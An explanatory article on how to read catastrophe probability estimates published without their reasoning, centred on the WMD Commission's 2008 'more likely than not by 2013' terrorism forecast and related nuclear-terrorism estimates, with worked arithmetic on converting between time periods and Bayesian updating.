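# Probability estimates of catastrophe in expert reports that do not show their analysis

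## What is a probability statement without shown analysis?

A probability statement is a claim that a defined event has a given chance of happening within a given time, sometimes under a stated condition. Geological surveys, intelligence agencies and expert commissions publish such statements. Some also publish shown analysis, meaning the evidence, assumptions and steps that let a reader see how they reached the figure and check it. Others print only the figure, or a phrase such as "likely", which readers must take on trust. That trust is harder to justify when the event is a catastrophe, because catastrophes are rare, the evidence about them is thin, and governments may adopt costly policies based on the figure.

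A well-known example comes from the WMD Commission, a nine-member body that the US Congress created to study terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. In December 2008, the commission forecast that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use such a weapon "somewhere in the world by the end of 2013". It repeated the forecast at the start of a progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking* (2009).

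That sentence has six parts, which are easier to see beside a different kind of forecast. *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (Aagaard, Blair and colleagues, 2016) summarises such a forecast for the public.

| Part | Weapons of mass destruction | Bay Area earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Terrorists use such a weapon | At least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater |
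| Place | Anywhere in the world | San Francisco Bay region |
| Deadline | End of 2013 | Before 2043 |
| Condition | Unless the world acts decisively and urgently | None |
| Chance | More likely than not | 72% |
| Who believes it | Nine commissioners | A working group on California earthquake probabilities |

### Changing one part at a time

The forecast event is ambiguous because "weapon of mass destruction" has several meanings. In the Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee*, commissioner Graham Allison presented the forecast as the answer to a question about a nuclear or biological attack. US prosecutors use the term more widely. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Suspect in Boston Marathon Attack Charged* (2013) announced a charge of using a weapon of mass destruction for an attack with an improvised explosive device. That attack killed three people in April 2013,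 inside the commission's deadline, so it fulfils the forecast under the prosecutors' meaning but not under Allison's. Even the narrower meaning includes attacks far smaller than the destroyed city many readers will have pictured. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* quotes commissioner Henry Sokolski, who said the government estimate behind the forecast allowed for a single letter bomb that might kill one or several people.

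Narrowing the place a probability statement covers can lower the chance of an attack but can never raise it, because any attack in the United States is also an attack somewhere in the world.

The "unless" makes the commission's sentence a conditional forecast, one that holds only if something else is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the probability of A given B as P(A and B) divided by P(B), which may differ greatly from the plain probability of A. For example, the chance of an attack might be 60% if governments do little and 20% if they act. If they are as likely to act as not, the overall chance is 40%. Someone who believes all this can sincerely sign the commission's sentence and also think that an attack will probably not happen. Defense Daily's *Weapons Of Mass Destruction Pose Increasing Terrorist Risk To Nation* left out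 the condition and printed a stronger claim, that the chance of an attack was more than 50%.

"More likely than not" is a verbal probability, a chance given in words instead of a number. It means anything above 50%, so a person who thinks the chance is 51% and a person who thinks it is 99% can both use it truthfully. Small changes of wording also matter. When the commission's chairman, Bob Graham, presented the report, Government Technology quoted him as saying "likely", which many people would take to mean well above 51%.

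Allison told Congress that most of the nine commissioners behind the forecast had some background in the field "but were not experts", and that they and their staff had talked to more than 250 people who were. He also said the chairmen had aimed for unanimity from the outset, and the WMD Commission (2010) called the forecast a "unanimous threat assessment" in its later report card. Unanimity is easy to reach on a phrase as wide as "more likely than not", because nine people can agree on it while their own estimates differ by 40 percentage points. The commission published no individual estimates in either follow-up, so a reader of those documents can't tell whether the commissioners differed that widely.

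### The deadline, and converting between periods

A probability means little without its period. To get through five years with no attack, the world has to get through each single year with no attack. If every year carries the same chance *a*, the chance of *n* clear years in a row is (1 − *a*)^*n*. That has to equal 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of at least one attack over the whole period. Solving for *a* gives

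annual chance = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

If *p* is 51%, the annual chance is about 13% when *n* is five years and about 7% when *n* is ten years.

| Chance over the whole period | Annual chance if the period is 5 years | Annual chance if it is 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 13% | 7% |
| 70% | 21% | 11% |
| 90% | 37% | 21% |
| 99% | 60% | 37% |

The first column of results shows that the commission's phrase, "more likely than not" within five years, is consistent with annual chances as different as 13% and 60%.

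Dividing 51% by five would give 10%, which is too low. Rougier (2016), in *Converting probabilities between time-intervals*, allows that shortcut only when the old and new probabilities are both at most 10%. Small annual chances also add up to more than people tend to expect. A "100-year" event has a 1% chance of happening in any one year, but a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years and a 63% chance in a century, according to *Recurrence Interval Probabilities*, a table from California's emergency services office (Cal OES).

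Converting forecasts to annual chances can also reverse a comparison. The 72% earthquake forecast covers 30 years, so it works out to about 4% a year. That is less than a third of the lowest annual chance of terrorism that fits the commission's words, even though 72% looks more worrying than a chance just over 50%.

This assumes that the chance is the same every year. The commissioners thought the danger was growing. If so, 13% would be a kind of average, too high for 2009 and too low for 2013.

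### What can stand behind the number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic: with counts of past cases, a model, or a judgment.

Car insurers estimate risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, perhaps everyone in the same city. That set of past cases is the reference class, and the frequency of accidents within it is the base rate. The choice of class can determine the estimate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a record of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year. Many entries in such records are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody, and only one of the 42, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone. If incidents arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least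 one in any five years is above 99%, but the chance of at least one deadly incident is about 11%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which incidents count as the event.

Other lists give different rates. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 through 2019, or two every three years. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* finds 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 through 2020, about four a year, and 434 involving chemical agents. Counting chemical attacks as uses of weapons of mass destruction therefore gives a far higher base rate.

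A model derives the probability of an event from an account of how the event happens. The US Geological Survey's *Calculating the Earthquake Odds* explains an earlier Bay Area forecast of 70%, give or take 10 points, for the period before 2030. The motion of the Pacific Plate past the North American Plate loads strain onto the region's faults, and earthquakes release it. The scientists balanced these two processes to calculate the odds. A reader who doubts the result can dispute the rate of plate motion.

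When the counts are poor and no model is good enough, a probability has to come from judgment. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, recalls that during the Cuban Missile Crisis President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even". That is a subjective probability, a number expressing a person's degree of belief, whether or not data or a model support it. p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, is usually a subjective probability too. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, argues that experts' subjective probabilities can be a valuable addition to other evidence in public policy.

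A probability statement without shown analysis is hard to interpret. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is one in three if the unseen faces resemble the seen ones. But you have positive evidence for only one star in six faces, and as many as four of the six could have one. When an expert gives only a single number, readers can't tell how much of it reflects chance in the world and how much reflects gaps in the expert's evidence.

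Most real estimates mix the three. Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted 18 cases of actual or possible biological warfare in 85 years, which gives roughly 20% a year, and then cut this to 10% because many of the cases fell in rare wars between great powers. For human extinction by a biological weapon, an event with no past cases at all, they compared three methods:

- An informal survey at a 2008 conference gave a median of 2% by 2100 for an engineered pandemic.
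- A model of risky laboratory research gave between 0.00016% and 0.008% a century.
- An extrapolation from the death tolls of past attacks and wars gave between 0.005% and 0.014% a century.

The highest figure is more than ten thousand times the lowest. The laboratory model also depends on the assumption that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a figure the two authors call "somewhat arbitrary". Showing the analysis doesn't remove this guesswork, but it lets readers see which number is a guess and change it. A reader who prefers one in 1,000, for example, can multiply the result by ten.

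A forecaster who shows no analysis might point to a track record instead. The usual test of a track record is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A well-calibrated person's 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so the test doesn't work for a commission that issues one forecast and then dissolves.

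### Four faults that people run together

A frightening forecast can be baseless, wrong, vague or alarmist without being the other three, though critics often make all four complaints at once.

The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complains that the commission wrote more than 100 pages without explaining how it reached "more likely than not", beyond having talked to many experts. The complaint is about the missing reasoning and leaves open whether the estimate was right. The earthquake scientists' estimate of 72% would have been just as accurate if they had published it without their analysis.

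A probability can also be wrong when all its reasoning is shown. For example, an analyst might multiply a 25% chance in one year by five to get the chance over five years. The result is 125%, which is impossible; Rougier gives the correct figure as 76%. The error is easy to find because the analyst showed the calculation.

A probability statement can also be vague about the event, which more careful arithmetic can't fix. Lohn notes that questions about AI catastrophe leave unclear how much destruction would qualify. Two experts who both answer "10%" may have different events in mind, and so may two who answer "1%" and "20%", in which case they may not disagree.

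Alarming language concerns the words around the number. In October 2009 the WMD Commission wrote that 323 days had passed, that "the clock continues ticking" and that "we are now closer to a possible attack". If the chance of an attack before the deadline was 51% at the start and the yearly risk stayed constant, then after 323 days without an attack the chance for the remaining time had fallen to about 45%. It would have risen only if the yearly risk had grown fast enough to offset the shorter time left. The commissioners did believe the risk was growing, but the passage of time is not evidence of that. Printing the earthquake forecast beneath a newspaper photograph of a collapsed motorway would not make the forecast any less sound.

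### Raising a perceived threat and inflating it

Reports like the commission's are meant both to inform readers and to move them to act. The commissioners acknowledged both purposes. In their letter of transmittal, which Allison quoted in his Belfer Center testimony, they said they did not wish to frighten or to reassure, while the 2009 report's stated purpose was to alert the public and its representatives. Jane Harman, who then chaired a House subcommittee on terrorism risk, thought the balance was wrong. In remarks reported by the Arms Control Association, she said the task was to "educate and inform the American people, not terrify them".

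The two jobs can conflict because they call for different choices. Someone dividing a budget between anthrax and influenza needs the whole range of estimates, including the low end, and a narrow definition of the event. Someone trying to get a slow government to act will be tempted, even if they are honest, to use the high end and a definition broad enough to make the probability impressive. Lin (2012) describes intelligence analysts who feel obliged to present the worst case so that policymakers know how bad the harm could be, and adds that this case is rarely the most likely. Problems start when readers mistake the worst case for the most likely one. The two jobs don't have to conflict, since Aagaard and colleagues follow their 72% estimate with advice on simple precautions without weakening the estimate.

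Threat inflation is making a danger seem greater than the available evidence supports, so making people more worried is not a fault in itself. If the evidence supports a 60% chance of catastrophe and a report raises its readers' estimate from 20% to 50%, they still underestimate the danger. To show that a report inflates a threat, a critic needs an estimate of what the evidence does support. Lin gives the example of a US military build-up at a time when Washington had no good count of enemy missiles. A critic would need a better count to call that build-up excessive.

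*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004), a study of the case for the 2003 Iraq war, uses the range of claims that "disinterested experts would credit as plausible" as the benchmark for dangers that nobody can count. Claims beyond that range are inflation, while claims near its cautious end are ordinary conservatism. The test works well when experts roughly agree. But expert estimates for extinction by biological weapons differ by a factor of ten thousand, so hardly any number falls outside the range, and inflation becomes about as hard to prove as the forecast.

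Kaufmann also lists three signs that a critic can look for without knowing the true risk: a run of worst-case claims on unrelated questions, a double standard that favours frightening intelligence, and circular argument. All three are flaws in reasoning, so a critic can't find them when a report gives only a probability, such as "more likely than not", without the reasoning behind it.

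## What did the "more likely than not" warnings about weapons of mass destruction claim?

The Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism (the WMD Commission) published its forecast in December 2008, in a report called *World at Risk*. Congress had created the commission to follow up the work of the 9/11 Commission. As Graham and Talent (2008) described the assignment to the Senate in *Statement of Senator Bob Graham, Chairman, and Senator Jim Talent, Vice-Chairman*, the commissioners were to assess what the government was already doing to prevent WMD attacks, then give the president and Congress a strategy with practical recommendations, which did not require them to estimate a probability.

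The nine commissioners, five Democrats and four Republicans, had about six months. Besides the 250 or so interviews, they held nine hearings and travelled to Sandia National Laboratory in New Mexico and to London, Vienna and Moscow. In September 2008 they were waiting in Kuwait for a flight to Islamabad when a bomber destroyed the hotel where they planned to stay, killing sixty people. Graham later told Congress that this brought their work into "very personal focus" (transcript in House Armed Services Committee, *Preventing Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism*, 2010). But the weapon was a truck bomb, which terrorists in Pakistan could already use, so the attack was hardly evidence about biological or nuclear weapons.

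### The reasons the commissioners gave

Critics found no derivation of the "more likely than not" estimate in *World at Risk*. The Cato Institute complained of the missing reasoning and thought the commissioners should have analysed why earlier dire predictions had failed before issuing a new one. Benjamin Friedman, a Cato research fellow, said at a conference covered in Security Management's *Nuclear Threat* that the commissioners had made the claim "largely to change policy by generating alarm in headlines". Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, considered most of the recommendations sound, but in Arms Control Wonk's *WMD Terrorism Commission Report* (2008) he called the document a "laundry list" with no particular explanation of why a new era of proliferation should be starting.

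The commissioners did give reasons afterwards. Talent told the House Armed Services Committee that many people had asked "why 2013". He said the date was "our best belief", based on the interviews, documents and travel, that the threat was near-term. He added that Washington tends to put off important matters for urgent ones, and that the commissioners wanted to show that this one was both. The deadline therefore expressed a belief and also served as a message to Congress. This gives Friedman's suspicion some support, but it doesn't show that the belief was insincere.

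The fullest account came in January 2010, when the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) listed four factors behind the forecast:

- There was direct evidence that terrorists were trying to acquire such weapons.
- The weapons suited terrorists' tactics, because they do far more damage than it takes to obtain and deliver them.
- Terrorists had shown the global reach and organisation to get and use them.
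- Nuclear material and biological technology were spreading, so the opportunities were growing.

These are all reasons to think the chance is above zero, and the last is a reason to think it is rising, but none supports 55% over 10%. Allison's testimony, in the Belfer Center version, has the same gap. He attributed the growing danger to failed policies (North Korea had gone from two bombs' worth of material to ten, and Iran from no centrifuges to 5,000) and to advances in biotechnology that let more people kill on a large scale, but a risk can grow fivefold and still be small.

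Some of the commissioners' own evidence suggested a lower probability, at least for a catastrophic attack. Graham and Talent told the Senate that officials and outside experts believed no terrorist group could yet carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, because it is hard to turn a germ into an effective aerosol cloud. Al-Qaeda, the one group that experts judged intent on a nuclear attack against the United States, probably had neither the material nor the expertise. The commissioners replied that either situation could change quickly if a group recruited a few people with the right knowledge. The danger of a catastrophe by 2013 therefore depended on the chance that a group would recruit such people and succeed with their help within those five years. That chance could have been estimated and the estimate debated, but Graham and Talent gave no figure for it.

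The number of interviews does not make up for the missing analysis either. Milton Leitenberg, a well-known sceptic about bioterrorism, said in an email reported in The Register's *Censored scenes from the Congress WMD report* that the commission had not consulted him or two other experts he had contacted, though a staff member had everything he had written. Even a balanced list of 250 interviewees would help readers only if they knew what the interviewers had asked about probability and what answers they got.

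### One letter or a destroyed city

Sokolski came closest to describing the figure's origin. According to the Arms Control Association, he said in January 2009 that the government estimate behind it allowed for a single letter bomb, a nuclear attack that was "extremely unlikely", or no attack at all.

Some invented numbers show what follows from defining the event so broadly. Suppose that over five years there is a 50% chance of a small attack like the letter, a 2% chance of a biological attack with mass casualties, and a 0.5% chance of a nuclear attack. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

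1 − (0.50 × 0.98 × 0.995) = 51%

The commission's sentence is then true, but the chance of a catastrophe is only 2.5%. Removing both kinds of catastrophe from the sum would lower the total by about one percentage point. People who read the sentence and picture a ruined city will overestimate the risk of that outcome about twentyfold, because they assign the probability of the mildest case to the worst one.

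The commission's leaders, Graham and Talent, sometimes defined the event even more broadly. They told the Senate that it covered nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons, although the commission had chosen to concentrate on nuclear and biological ones because those could kill the most people. This definition is much broader than the nuclear or biological attack Allison described. Recorded events involving chemical agents averaged about 14 a year between 1990 and 2020, so if any such event counts, the warning described something nearly certain as only "more likely than not".

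Graham disagreed with people who thought that a letter was not mass destruction. At a public discussion on 11 December 2008, the Arms Control Association reported, he pointed out that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, had also set off a panic and an investigation that cost billions of dollars. That is a fair point, since deaths are not the only harm. But to illustrate the danger, the WMD Commission's 2009 progress report used an intelligence projection in which a crop duster releases one or two kilograms of anthrax spores and kills more Americans than died in the Second World War. The commission therefore argued for urgency with a much larger attack than the one Graham used to defend the breadth of the forecast.

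Harman objected to the report's tone. "It's time to retire the fear card," she said on 2 December. According to The Register, she also called much of the report important and said that Congress had already done a lot to reduce the threat. She did not say in these remarks that the probability was wrong.

Sokolski, one of the report's nine signatories, thought a single letter could make the forecast come true, but he left his doubts about the estimate out of the dissent he wrote for the report, *Additional View of Commissioner Henry Sokolski*. There he agreed that biological terrorism was more likely than nuclear terrorism, but objected that the commission had neglected the spread of nuclear weapons to states. He also described how little information the commissioners had on some subjects. Fewer than half of them received the one classified briefing on North Korea, and the administration refused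 the full commission access to detailed studies of Russian help for Iran's nuclear weapons programme.

His account also weakens the commission's best endorsement. Graham told the House Armed Services Committee that the forecast was the intelligence community's assessment too, and the WMD Commission reported that the Director of National Intelligence had publicly agreed with it. If the commissioners took their forecast from a government estimate, the government's agreement adds little independent support.

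### Where the phrase came from

Allison had been making similar forecasts for more than a decade. The political scientist John Mueller collected several of them, which the Cato Institute reprinted, and others appear in Allison's own articles.

| When | Event | Place | Deadline | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Acts of nuclear terrorism | American targets | End of the decade | "Every reason to anticipate" |
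| 2004 | Nuclear terrorist attack | America | Within a decade | More likely than not |
| April 2008 | "A nuclear 9/11" | Not specified | 2014 | More likely than not |
| December 2008, with the commission | Terrorist use of any weapon of mass destruction | Anywhere | End of 2013 | More likely than not |
| 2018, recalling 2004 | Terrorists explode a nuclear bomb | Anywhere | Within a decade | More likely than not |
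| 2018, new forecast | Successful nuclear terrorist attack | Anywhere | End of 2024 | 51% or higher |

The first five warnings included a condition, such as "on the current path" or "absent significant additional preventive actions". Mueller called the end date "an ever-receding target", noting that Allison repeated the 2004 judgment in 2006 without shortening the period.

Allison (2018), an article with the same main title as his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, recalls that the book was originally meant to argue only that a nuclear terrorist attack was inevitable on the current path and preventable on another. Referees warned him that people in Washington would ask how likely an attack was now, because they are moved by what could happen on their watch. At the referees' "urging", he added a subjective probability, his best judgment, to the final text. He evidently believed it, because he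 also bet colleagues $51 of his money against $49 of theirs that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur before the end of 2014. He lost those bets, though whether that refuted the estimate is a separate question.

In that 2018 account, the 2004 forecast is of a bomb exploding "somewhere in the world", but the sentence Mueller quoted from page 15 of the book is about an attack "on America". A slip of memory could explain the change, and by April 2008 Allison was already writing about an attack on "one of the great cities of the world". The forecast Mueller quoted is bolder than the 2018 version, because an attack on Moscow or Mumbai would not fulfil it. Someone who believes the forecast about America must put the worldwide chance at least as high.

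The commission's sentence uses Allison's phrase and nearly the same deadline, but it covers a much broader event. The published testimony doesn't identify who proposed the wording, so the resemblance is only suggestive. Still, the commission's estimate could have been derived from Allison's. His 2004 claim implies at least a 51% chance in ten years, and 51% works out to about 7% a year, or 30% over five years. If a biological attack is as likely as a nuclear one, and independent of it, the chance of at least one of them in five years is 1 − (0.70 × 0.70), or 51%.

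The commissioners offered no such calculation in their testimony, and the match may be a coincidence. But a nuclear attack accounts for half the danger in this reconstruction and almost none in Sokolski's. A government that believed either one would describe the risk as "more likely than not", but it would spend heavily on guarding uranium if it believed the reconstruction and might start by protecting the mail if it believed Sokolski.

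### The Lugar survey

Before joining the commission's forecast, Allison defended his own in *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?*, an April 2008 article in The Washington Times. The estimates he cited included a survey by Senator Richard Lugar, a mathematical model by Matthew Bunn, and a figure from the physicist Richard Garwin. The three differ greatly in how much analysis they show.

Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published his survey in 2005. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) examines it in detail. Lugar and his staff approached 132 specialists they knew and got answers from 85. He warned that the result was "not meant to be a scientific poll". The questions on biological and chemical weapons specified a major attack with numerous fatalities, and the question on radiological weapons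 specified a "dirty bomb" affecting a large part of a city.

| Type of attack | Within 5 years: median (average) | Within 10 years: median (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, anywhere in the world | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Biological | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Chemical | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Radiological | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

The averages are mostly well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On nuclear attack, the answers ranged from 0 to 100%. Lugar's report showed the spread in charts but did not record how the respondents reached their numbers. The commission did not show the spread among its nine members. Booker and colleagues found suspiciously many answers around 50% in Lugar's survey. For a nuclear attack within ten years, 13 of the 79 answers lay between 50% and 59%, against one in each of the neighbouring bands. Some of those 13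 respondents may have meant only that they had no idea.

Lugar also wrote that the combined risk of an attack with any of these weapons was "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. He gave no method, and Booker and colleagues could not reproduce either figure from the averages or medians. However, treating the four medians as independent risks gives a 48% chance of at least one attack over five years and 67% over ten, which round to Lugar's numbers. If his staff used this method, much of the combined risk came from the dirty bomb. Without it, the five-year figure falls to 31%, and nuclear and major biological attacks together come to only 19%. The survey therefore gives some support to a forecast like the commission's if every type of weapon counts, but very little if only the kind of attack most readers feared counts.

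Later writers often lost these distinctions. In an appendix to the same study, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) collected examples:

- The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, ran the headline "US Survey: Next Decade Holds a 70 Percent Chance of a Nuclear Terrorist Act". The 70% was for all four types of weapon together.
- A Montana thesis reported a nearly 30% chance of a nuclear attack on US soil, when the question had been about the whole world.
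- A library blog announced a "30 to 40 percent increase" in the likelihood of attacks, turning a probability into a rate of growth.
- A university presentation took the 50% to be the chance of an event like 9/11.

A witness at a House hearing in 2005 described the experts' consensus as a 50% chance within ten years, and said he thought the experts were too optimistic. Most of these errors made the danger sound worse. Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing the survey also left out Lugar's caution about it.

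### Bunn's model

Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, is the only one of the three who published every step of his analysis. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), he first concedes that nobody can calculate the risk reliably. The model is meant to make the assumptions explicit. It assigns a probability to each stage, from a terrorist group's decision to seek a bomb to the explosion.

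His worked example has two capable groups, each with a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year. A group can try to get a weapon or material in four ways.

| Method | Chance the group chooses it | Chance it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
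| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to 20%, the chance that an attempt yields a weapon or material. Bunn then assumes a 40% chance that the group can turn what it has into a working bomb, and a 70% chance that it can deliver and detonate the bomb. Multiplying the three gives a 5.6% chance of an attack per attempt. With 0.6 attempts a year, the annual chance of an attack is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%, and the chance over ten years is 29%.

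Readers can dispute Bunn's individual numbers. Bunn writes that known attempts over the previous fifteen years imply a 10% to 20% chance per year that each group makes an attempt, and that his 30% allows for undetected attempts. A reader who counts only the known attempts gets a ten-year risk of 11% to 21%. Bunn himself shows that halving both the chance of getting the material and the chance of turning it into a bomb cuts the ten-year risk to 8%.

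Because Bunn shows his calculation, readers can also catch mistakes in it, which they couldn't do with "more likely than not" alone. The printed equation for a single attempt has 0.5 where the list of inputs has 0.05, but the answer beside it is correct. A later example looks more seriously wrong. Bunn imagines a counterterrorism policy that removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40%, and calculates that it would reduce the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%. He appears to have applied the 40% cut to the yearly figure of 0.034 instead of the per-attempt figure of 0.056. With 0.056, the ten-year risk would be about 15%, so the policy would halve the risk rather than cut it by two-thirds.

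Bunn's inputs are still judgments, and he calls the set only "one plausible estimate". He says his 29% matches the Lugar average "by chance", but Allison's article mentions the match without this caveat, so the two methods seem to confirm each other. A figure of 29% is also odd support for a claim of more than 50%.

### Garwin and Mueller

Garwin, who helped to design the hydrogen bomb, told Congress in March 2007 that there was "maybe 20 percent per year probability" of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city. Asked to confirm the number, he repeated it and added, "Could be 10 percent, not 100 percent." Arms Control Wonk's *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007) quotes the exchange, which contains no calculation for either figure. Lewis objected there that 20% a year means nearly 90% over ten years. At 10% a year, the ten-year figure is 65%. Lewis would have put the chance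 about ten times lower, given how hard it is to get the material for a bomb, and he preferred Bunn's calculation because its assumptions were visible.

Mueller also divides the plot into steps, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Garwin. Security Management reported that at the Cato conference he called terrorists' chance of getting nuclear weapons "almost vanishingly small", because they would have to acquire plutonium or highly enriched uranium, find the knowledge and equipment, build the bomb and transport it. In a longer version he counts twenty obstacles. A group with an even chance of overcoming each one would have about a one in a million chance of overcoming all twenty (0.5^20). If its chance at each obstacle were one in three, its overall chance would be about one in 3.5 billion.

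This analysis is as open as Bunn's, but its result depends partly on how finely Mueller divides the plot. Bunn's group has to get the material, build the bomb and deliver it, while Mueller's has to pass twenty tests, and each additional test at even odds halves the estimated chance of success. The multiplication also treats the obstacles as independent, although a group skilled and disciplined enough to pass the first ten would probably have better than even odds on the eleventh. Michael Levi, another analyst of nuclear terrorism, showed how sensitive the method is to its assumptions. With ten obstacles and an 80% chance at each, the group succeeds about 11% of the time, which is roughly twice Bunn's figure for a single attempt and a hundred thousand times Mueller's one in a million.

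Bunn noted in 2006 that informed observers put the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack on a major city within a decade anywhere from 1% to 50%. Garwin's later figure, converted to ten years, is far above 50%. In *Framing the Questions*, a survey of estimates of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, Scouras also found that they "differ widely". With a range this wide, a commission could find an expert to support almost any forecast, so it has good reason to show which estimates it used and why.

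### What happened to the sentence

According to the Cato Institute, hundreds of news reports led with the forecast. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism collected some of the coverage on its website, including CNN's "Biological terror attack likely by 2013, panel says" and The Hill's "WMD panel says major terrorist attack likely by 2013". Both headlines dropped the condition and changed the event. A "major" attack excludes Sokolski's letter. The commissioners wrote that an attack of some kind was more likely than not and that a biological one was more likely than a nuclear one. CNN's headline doesn't follow from that, and in the reconstruction above, the biological risk is only 30%. The Register pointed out that the Houston Chronicle had changed the location of the attack to the United States.

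Politicians varied in how carefully they quoted the warning. Lieberman (2008), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Joseph Lieberman*, read the whole sentence to a Senate hearing, including the condition, and praised the effect of its "thirty-eight words". A newsletter from Senator Wicker's office, *Bipartisan Commission Warns Of Biological Attack By 2013* (2008), has CNN's error in its title. Even Graham, the commission's chairman, left out the "unless" when he spoke at George Washington University in October 2009, as quoted in The GW Hatchet's *Former senators discuss WMD threat at Elliott School* (2009).

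In its January 2010 report card, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism strengthened the claim. Graham and Talent wrote that plans must assume that what is likely "WILL occur". It is prudent to prepare for an attack that may never come, but they also described the likely event as one that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies". The 2008 claim had covered any terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction, and the report card gives no new probability for the larger event. Thirteen months after telling the Senate that no group could yet mount a mass-casualty biological attack, Graham and Talent also wrote that developing and using bioweapons was "well within" al-Qaeda's present capabilities.

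The WMD Commission had some influence on policy. It reported that Congress had extended its work by a year because of the urgency of its assessment. In January 2009, a month after *World at Risk* appeared, President George W. Bush ordered a review of security at laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and later that year Senators Lieberman and Susan Collins introduced a bill that included several of the commission's proposals. A laboratory review was the first action the commission had recommended, so the order is better evidence that its recommendations influenced policy than that its forecast did.

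## What did the years without an attack prove?

The ten years covered by Allison's 2004 estimate ended in December 2014 without a nuclear terrorist attack. In 2018 Allison argued that this did not show the estimate to be wrong. A coin weighted to land heads 51% of the time still lands tails 49% of the time, so one tails is little evidence against that weighting. Two tails in a row come up about one time in four. Allison thought only "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack could refute his estimate. He stood by it and gave the same odds, 51% or higher, for the decade ending in 2024, which he called "the second flip of the coin".

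That deadline also passed without an attack. UN News (2026) reported that there has never been a nuclear terrorist attack, but noted that the term has no strict definition and can cover strikes on nuclear power plants. According to The Jerusalem Post, drones from Iran or one of its proxies targeted the only nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates in May 2026, and the country called this a "terrorist attack". The incident doesn't make Allison's forecasts correct, because it came after 2024 and the 2004 forecast was about a bomb exploding.

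Allison's arithmetic is sound. Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if the observed result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring under it. With a coin that has a 51% chance of heads, a run of tails doesn't fall below that threshold until the fifth toss (2.8%), which takes fifty years at one toss a decade. But people can lose confidence in an estimate long before they can reject it. Allison's example also assumes how the coin is weighted, which is what everyone disagreed about.

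### How much an empty decade counts

To calculate the loss with Bayes' rule, a reader multiplies the weight they gave each rival view beforehand by the probability of what then happened if that view was right, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For example, a reader in 2004 might have given equal weight to Allison's 51% and a sceptic's 5% per decade.

| | 51% view | 5% view |
|---|---|---|
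| Starting weight | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of an empty decade | 49% | 95% |
| Weight × chance | 0.245 | 0.475 |
| Weight after one empty decade | 34% | 66% |
| Weight after two empty decades | 21% | 79% |

The 34% is 0.245 / (0.245 + 0.475), and repeating the calculation with starting weights of 34% and 66% gives the last row. The reader's forecast for the coming decade, the weighted average of the two views, falls from 28% to 21% and then to 15%. Each decade without an attack nearly doubles the odds in the sceptic's favour, but it doesn't refute the other view.

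How much a reader should lower their estimate depends on what they believed at the start. Someone who was 90% sure of Allison's figure in 2004 would still be 71% sure after two decades without an attack. If the rival view is instead Bunn's 29% per decade, and the two start with equal weight, Allison's figure is left with 32%. A reader who first treated every chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible would lower their estimate of the chance per decade from 50% to 33% after the first decade and 25% after the second. Allison did not lower his, which makes sense only if he was certain of the 51% from the start or thought the danger had grown enough to offset the years without an attack. Certainty seems unlikely, as he credited the new estimate to his "gut" and admitted that he might have slipped from analysis into advocacy.

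Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, think the data on nuclear terrorism are too thin for any probability to mean much, and put it in the same category as an invasion by hostile aliens. If they are right, Allison's estimate is as meaningless as the sceptic's. They also show, by accident, how much depends on the period, because they list Allison's "more likely than not" as an annual chance. At 51% a year, the chance of twenty years without an attack would have been less than one in a million, so those years would have all but ruled out the estimate.

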